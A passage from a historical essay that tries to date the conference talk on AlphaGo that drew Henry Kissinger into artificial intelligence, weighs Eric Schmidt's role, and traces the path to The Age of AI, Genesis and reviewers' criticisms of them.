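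Kissinger's description of the talk is the evidence hardest to reconcile with 2016. A speaker in Dresden would hardly have described AlphaGo as a program that had yet to challenge champions, since it had already beaten Lee that March. The victory was the best thing the speaker had to tell, and Kissinger would have had no reason to leave it out two years later if he had heard about it. He also writes that he was amazed a computer could master Go at all, which he could have learned from a newspaper after March 2016.

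There is a difficulty with 2015 too, because DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo until more than seven months after the Austrian meeting. A speaker who discussed it there in June 2015 would have been revealing unpublished work to about 130 outsiders, including executives of other companies.

That is less of an obstacle than it first appears. DeepMind's interest in Go was already public, since Maddison, Huang and colleagues had published their move-predicting network in December 2014, and its results were good enough to present in a talk. The meeting was also closed to reporters, and its rule kept guests from attributing anything they heard, so a speaker had reason to be more open there than in public. Kissinger chose the words "would soon challenge" himself in 2018, when he knew what AlphaGo had gone on to do. The speaker need not have announced a match, or even used the name AlphaGo, which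 Kissinger mentions only when he describes what happened after the talk.

The self-play detail is still hard to explain if Kissinger heard the talk in June 2015. The 2014 network had learned only from human games, and DeepMind had not yet published any work on training a Go program through self-play. Either the speaker disclosed unpublished work, or Kissinger added this detail too from later reading. He may also have heard about Go at both meetings, since he and Hassabis attended each, and a man in his nineties could easily have remembered two June weekends as one talk. That would explain nearly all the conflicting evidence, but no direct evidence supports it.

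The essay's own dating, the list of topics and the state of the Go program all favour Bilderberg 2015. The dates given in 2019 and 2021 count against it, but anyone could have reached them by counting back from the wrong year. The program's secrecy also counts against it, though the meeting was private, which partly explains why someone would have discussed the program there. The identification is still an inference, and a diary, a conference programme or another guest's recollection could overturn it.

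### Who gave the talk

Hassabis is the likely speaker. He was on the list in both years, and "his machine" is a natural way to describe AlphaGo if the speaker ran the company that built it. The Guardian guessed in June 2015 that Google's people would lead the session on AI, and Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About This Year’s Bilderberg Meeting* carried the same guess, qualified with "presumably". The guess was a reasonable one to make from the guest list without access to the programme.

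In a talk at the Nixon Foundation in March 2025, Schmidt said that he had introduced Kissinger to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and that Kissinger became friends with both (Losey, 2025, *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*). In Losey's report, Schmidt does not connect Hassabis with the lecture, so his remarks do not settle which conference it was. He could have introduced the two men just after Kissinger heard the lecture, or years later in New York or over a video call.

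No statement by Hassabis about the session has turned up either. The most promising place to look is *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis whose publisher advertises "unprecedented access" to him.

Someone else could have given the talk, since Google had other guests in Austria and a colleague could have presented DeepMind's work. Schmidt was not the speaker, because Kissinger remembers him standing in the doorway.

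## Eric Schmidt's part and the road to The Age of AI

Kissinger did not mention Schmidt in the 2018 essay. Eighteen months later he publicly thanked Schmidt for bringing him into the field, and by the end of 2021 he remembered Schmidt as the man who made him listen to the talk. Schmidt has often told the story of their friendship, but usually starts with Kissinger's attack on Google.

### Kissinger's versions

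On 5 November 2019 Kissinger spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. The Sociable's *‘Google is a threat to civilization’* (2019) is hostile to Kissinger but quotes him at length. Explaining "how I came into this field", he said that Schmidt had invited him to give a speech at Google, and that he opened it by calling the company "a threat to civilization as I understand it". He said this was the start of their friendship, and that Schmidt introduced him to many AI researchers over the years. The quoted remarks do not mention a conference session or Go. Kissinger was speaking at Schmidt's event, so he had a reason to be generous to his host.

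The session came up again two years later, when Kissinger and Schmidt were promoting their book. Kissinger told Newsweek in November 2021 that he had almost skipped a conference session on AI, but that Schmidt "stopped me; he persuaded me to stay."

In his interview with TIME the same month, Kissinger again described his visit to Google. He had not wanted one company to have a monopoly on supplying information, especially if it adjusted that information to what the public wanted or found plausible. Schmidt had him meet the people who worked on Google's algorithms, to show him that results were not chosen arbitrarily. Kissinger said the meeting did not remove his fear, "but that's how I got into it." Later, when Kissinger was in his nineties, Schmidt "set up little seminars of four or five people", which met every three or four weeks.

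Kissinger gave his fullest account that December at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said he had been trying to avoid the lecture when "Eric stood in the door of the room" and urged him to go back in because the talk would raise fundamental issues. He added that he did not know Schmidt very well then.

### Schmidt's versions

Schmidt usually leaves out the session. When the podcaster Tim Ferriss asked him in October 2021 how he came to work with Kissinger (*Eric Schmidt — The Promises and Perils of AI*), Schmidt said they had met at Bilderberg about 12 years earlier. Schmidt's father had worked for the Nixon administration and considered Kissinger a hero. Kissinger told Schmidt that his only problem with Google was "that you're going to destroy the world", so Schmidt invited him to speak at the company. The employees enjoyed the criticism, and the two men became friends.

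By November 2024 Schmidt was describing that first conversation differently. Bonette (2024), in *Eric Schmidt ’76, Former Google CEO, Talks About the Future of AI*, reports that he told a Princeton audience Kissinger had asked how to remove unfavourable search results about himself.

In March 2025, at the Nixon Library, Schmidt described a later turning point. Kissinger had asked to try one of Dario Amodei's latest AI models and prompted it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. According to Losey's report of the talk, Schmidt said the detailed answer made Kissinger fully understand the power of AI for the first time. Losey believes the model came from Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. If so, Kissinger had written the essay, and perhaps the first book, before he saw this demonstration.

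In January 2026, Schmidt called Kissinger "my best friend and mentor" in an interview with Blum (2026), in *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger*. Blum retells the Google visit and adds that Schmidt helped Kissinger with his first iPad and his first selfie, but does not mention the AlphaGo session. Blum puts their first meeting early in Schmidt's time as Google's chief executive, which began in 2001, but Schmidt's accounts from 2021 and 2024 point to about 2009.

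The story that Schmidt kept Kissinger in the room therefore comes from Kissinger and from the preface to their book, which Schmidt signed.

### Where the versions conflict

Most of these accounts could fit together. Schmidt and Kissinger met around 2009, Kissinger spoke at Google, and some years later Schmidt urged him to hear a talk on AI. The Google visit could have started Kissinger's worry about who controls information, and the talk could have started his worry about machines whose reasoning nobody can follow. He wrote about both worries in the essay.

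In his 2018 essay, Kissinger said the opening of the talk kept him in the room, but in 2021 he credited Schmidt. Both could be true if Schmidt sent him back before the speaker began, and the Chatham House Rule might explain why he left Schmidt out of the essay. But the accounts that place Schmidt at the session all date from the last two months of 2021, when the two men were promoting their book, and may all come from one version of the story they had agreed on.

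Kissinger's remark that he hardly knew Schmidt is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. By Schmidt's dates, they had known each other for at least six years at the time of the session, and both men say that the Google speech began their friendship. Kissinger may have confused the session with their first meeting, which Schmidt also places at Bilderberg. Alternatively, the speech may have come after the session, as none of these accounts gives its date.

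Kissinger's accounts also differ on who organised the discussions that followed. In the essay, he wrote that he had organised them himself, with the help of acquaintances. In TIME he said that Schmidt had set up the seminars, and at the Council on Foreign Relations he said that "with Eric's help, we created groups". Kissinger may have chosen the questions while Schmidt found the experts, since he was much better placed to know them. Readers in 2018 could not have learned from the essay that a former head of Google had helped to arrange the discussions.

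Schmidt, who urged Kissinger to hear the talk, had money and reputation at stake in how people saw artificial intelligence. He was executive chairman of Google until 2015 and then of Alphabet, its new parent company, so his company owned DeepMind whether the talk took place in 2015 or 2016. If the talk was about AlphaGo, he was urging Kissinger to hear about his own company's work. Schmidt also sat on Bilderberg's steering committee, though it is unclear whether he had joined it by 2015. None of this means that he gave Kissinger bad advice, since AlphaGo was important.

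### From the seminars to the book

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's new college of computing, published their first joint work, *The Metamorphosis*, in The Atlantic in August 2019. They wrote that they had been meeting for three years. They called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and argued that trying to halt it would leave the future to people with more courage. Kissinger had not argued this in his own essay. They used almost the same sentence in their book, and several of the book's critics objected to it.

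According to Schmidt, the book was Kissinger's idea. Schmidt told Ferriss that they recruited Huttenlocher because he was a good friend and a good enough scientist to make sure their claims were accurate. The three met every Sunday during the pandemic, and Huttenlocher told Newsweek that the meetings lasted two to four hours.

The result came out in November 2021. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021), in *The Age of AI*, retell the conference story in the first lines of the preface:

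- AI "appeared on the agenda of a conference" five years earlier.
- "One of us" nearly missed the session because he expected a technical discussion outside his usual concerns.
- "Another" urged him to reconsider, because AI would soon affect nearly every field of human endeavour.

The preface does not mention Go or name the conference, the speaker or either of the two men. Readers can infer that the men were Kissinger and Schmidt, because the third author joined the discussions later. Some of the wording, such as "on the verge of" missing the session, comes almost directly from the 2018 essay. The preface replaces the speaker's opening with advice from a colleague. It also describes the dialogues as something "we set out together" to hold, though Kissinger had earlier said he organised them.

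In the preface, Kissinger and his co-authors write that in 2018 and 2019 Meredith Potter, who assisted Kissinger, "helped us translate our ideas into articles". The 2018 article was presumably the essay Kissinger had signed alone. If so, his co-authors came to see it as partly the product of their shared discussions.

### New examples for the same argument

The first chapter opens with AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish at chess. In a second match the following year, according to the book, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. It sacrificed pieces that human players considered vital, including its queen. Using AlphaZero as the example also avoids the essay's mistake about how AlphaGo learned.

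A week before the book came out, Schmidt gave Ferriss three examples of recent progress. The first was still AlphaGo, but the other two matched the book's. Schmidt had been in the room when AlphaGo beat the top players in Korea and China, and he said it had inspired Kissinger's essay, though he misremembered the title as something like "The End of History".

The second example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at MIT announced in 2020. They trained a program on data about the structure of some 2,000 molecules and how well each one stopped bacteria from growing. According to the book, the program then searched 61,000 other molecules for any that should kill bacteria, did not resemble existing antibiotics and were unlikely to be toxic. Only one met all three conditions. In the book's account, the program only searches a list that people gave it, but Schmidt said at the Council on Foreign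 Relations that one network had generated candidates and another had graded them.

Halicin made the argument harder to dismiss because a drug has to work on real bacteria, while a skeptic could say that AlphaZero's success shows only how narrow chess is. When Schmidt told the story, Kissinger interrupted to say that the researchers "didn't know why" the drug worked, which was the third worry from his essay.

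The last example is GPT-3, an OpenAI program that produces text in response to a prompt. *The Age of AI* reprints the program's reply to a group of philosophers who had written about its abilities. According to the reply, GPT-3 could understand things but had no moral sense and could not think independently. The book adds that nobody can judge how original the reply was without comparing it with the philosophers' commentaries.

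The essay's main conclusion from these cases is that AI may reveal parts of reality that human reason has not reached and perhaps cannot reach. People used to treat a mystery either as a problem for reason to solve later or as something divine. The essay argues that AI adds another possibility, a correct answer that people can use but not understand. It drops Kissinger's claim that AI sets its own objectives and says that developers gave each of these programs its goal.

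Kissinger also improved his argument about philosophy, which had conflicted with his own dates for the printing press in the essay. He told TIME that Galileo and other pioneers had to test their thinking against an established religious view of the world, while today's technologists have no dominant philosophy to constrain them and "can run wild". This version does not depend on whether the philosophy or the technology came first.

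*Genesis* followed in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death, with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, replacing Huttenlocher as co-author. According to Losey, Schmidt said that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter the week before he died. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the book includes the story of the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which recalls the Incas in the 2018 essay. The book's advice is quite different from the essay's. Kissinger had wanted human thinkers to guide the technology, but in *Genesis* he and his co-authors write that in defence and diplomacy only AI itself can manage some of AI's risks.

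### What reviewers thought of The Age of AI

Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who wrote on foreign policy, reviewed *The Age of AI* warmly in *Our AI Odyssey* (Nye, 2021). He praised its "lucidity and wisdom" and accepted its warning that AI challenges the primacy of human reason. When he tried GPT-3, it took less than a minute to produce a plausible false news story about him, and he worried about what such programs could do just before an election. He complained that the book offered too few solutions. It proposed testing, professional certification and a national commission but did not explain how to achieve any of them.

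Marc Rotenberg, who works on AI policy, preferred Kissinger's essay. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the essay's warning about faster and larger mistakes was "nowhere to be found" in the book. This is too strong, since the first chapter says that AI makes errors "even a child would avoid". Rotenberg has a better point about Immanuel Kant, the Enlightenment philosopher. The book uses Kant's account of the limits of human knowledge to prepare readers for machines that know more. Rotenberg replies that Kant also urged people to use their own understanding and not defer to guardians, so he would hardly have welcomed machines that nobody can question. Kissinger had feared much the same thing in 2018.

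Doug Henwood, writing in The Nation, doubted that the machines were so impressive. He argued that success at chess or Go may owe more to the nature of those games than to the abilities of AI, because even driving a car is far less limited in scope. He also noted that editors had assembled a newspaper article supposedly by GPT-3 from the best parts of eight attempts. These were fair criticisms in 2021, but Henwood's broader claim, that the large payoff never quite arrives, has aged badly. He also did not think that Kissinger and Schmidt, who still owned about 1% of Google's parent company, should lead the conversation, and that objection does not depend on how good AI is.

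Meredith Whittaker, of the AI Now Institute, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, developed that objection in The American Prospect (2021). They argued that the book treats AI as a superhuman force arriving on its own, when a few companies build it, control the data and computing power behind it, and profit from it. The public could only adapt to an inevitable force, but people can refuse some of these companies' products, regulate the companies or break them up. Whittaker and Suchman wrote that campaigns against facial recognition and workplace surveillance had already shown that the public has a choice.

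The critics also alleged product placement. Most of the book's examples come from Google or companies it bought, while Microsoft appears for its racist chatbot and Facebook for its flawed content moderation. This is good evidence of a slant, though two of the three opening examples came from OpenAI and MIT, Huttenlocher's own university. The critics gave less attention to the book's statement that AI's advance may be inevitable but "its ultimate destination is not". That statement allows people a choice in how they use AI, but does not address whether they can refuse it.

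The preface illustrates the critics' complaint. In it, AI "appeared" on an agenda and an unnamed colleague explained how important it was. The preface does not mention that this colleague's company owned the laboratory behind the book's first example.

Schmidt came closest to an answer in a TIME interview, before the critics' review appeared online. The interviewer suggested that readers might find a warning about the speed of information hard to accept from someone who had built Google's business on it. "I did, I am guilty," Schmidt replied, and said that he and many others had built platforms that were sometimes faster than people could understand. He admitted that he had not expected governments to use the internet to interfere in elections. When Kissinger asked what he would have done if he had known, Schmidt said he did not know, but that he could have built different products, lobbied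 differently or warned people earlier.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt went a little further and blamed the business itself. He said a company that wants more revenue needs people's attention, and the way to get the most of it is to provoke outrage. He agreed with Kissinger that computer scientists should not be "solely in charge" of AI. But he also said he had ridiculed the European Union's draft AI law because it would kill the industry there, and he told TIME that small, "relatively elite" groups would probably have to work out the limits. Schmidt did not offer the public the power to say no, which Whittaker and Suchman wanted it to have.
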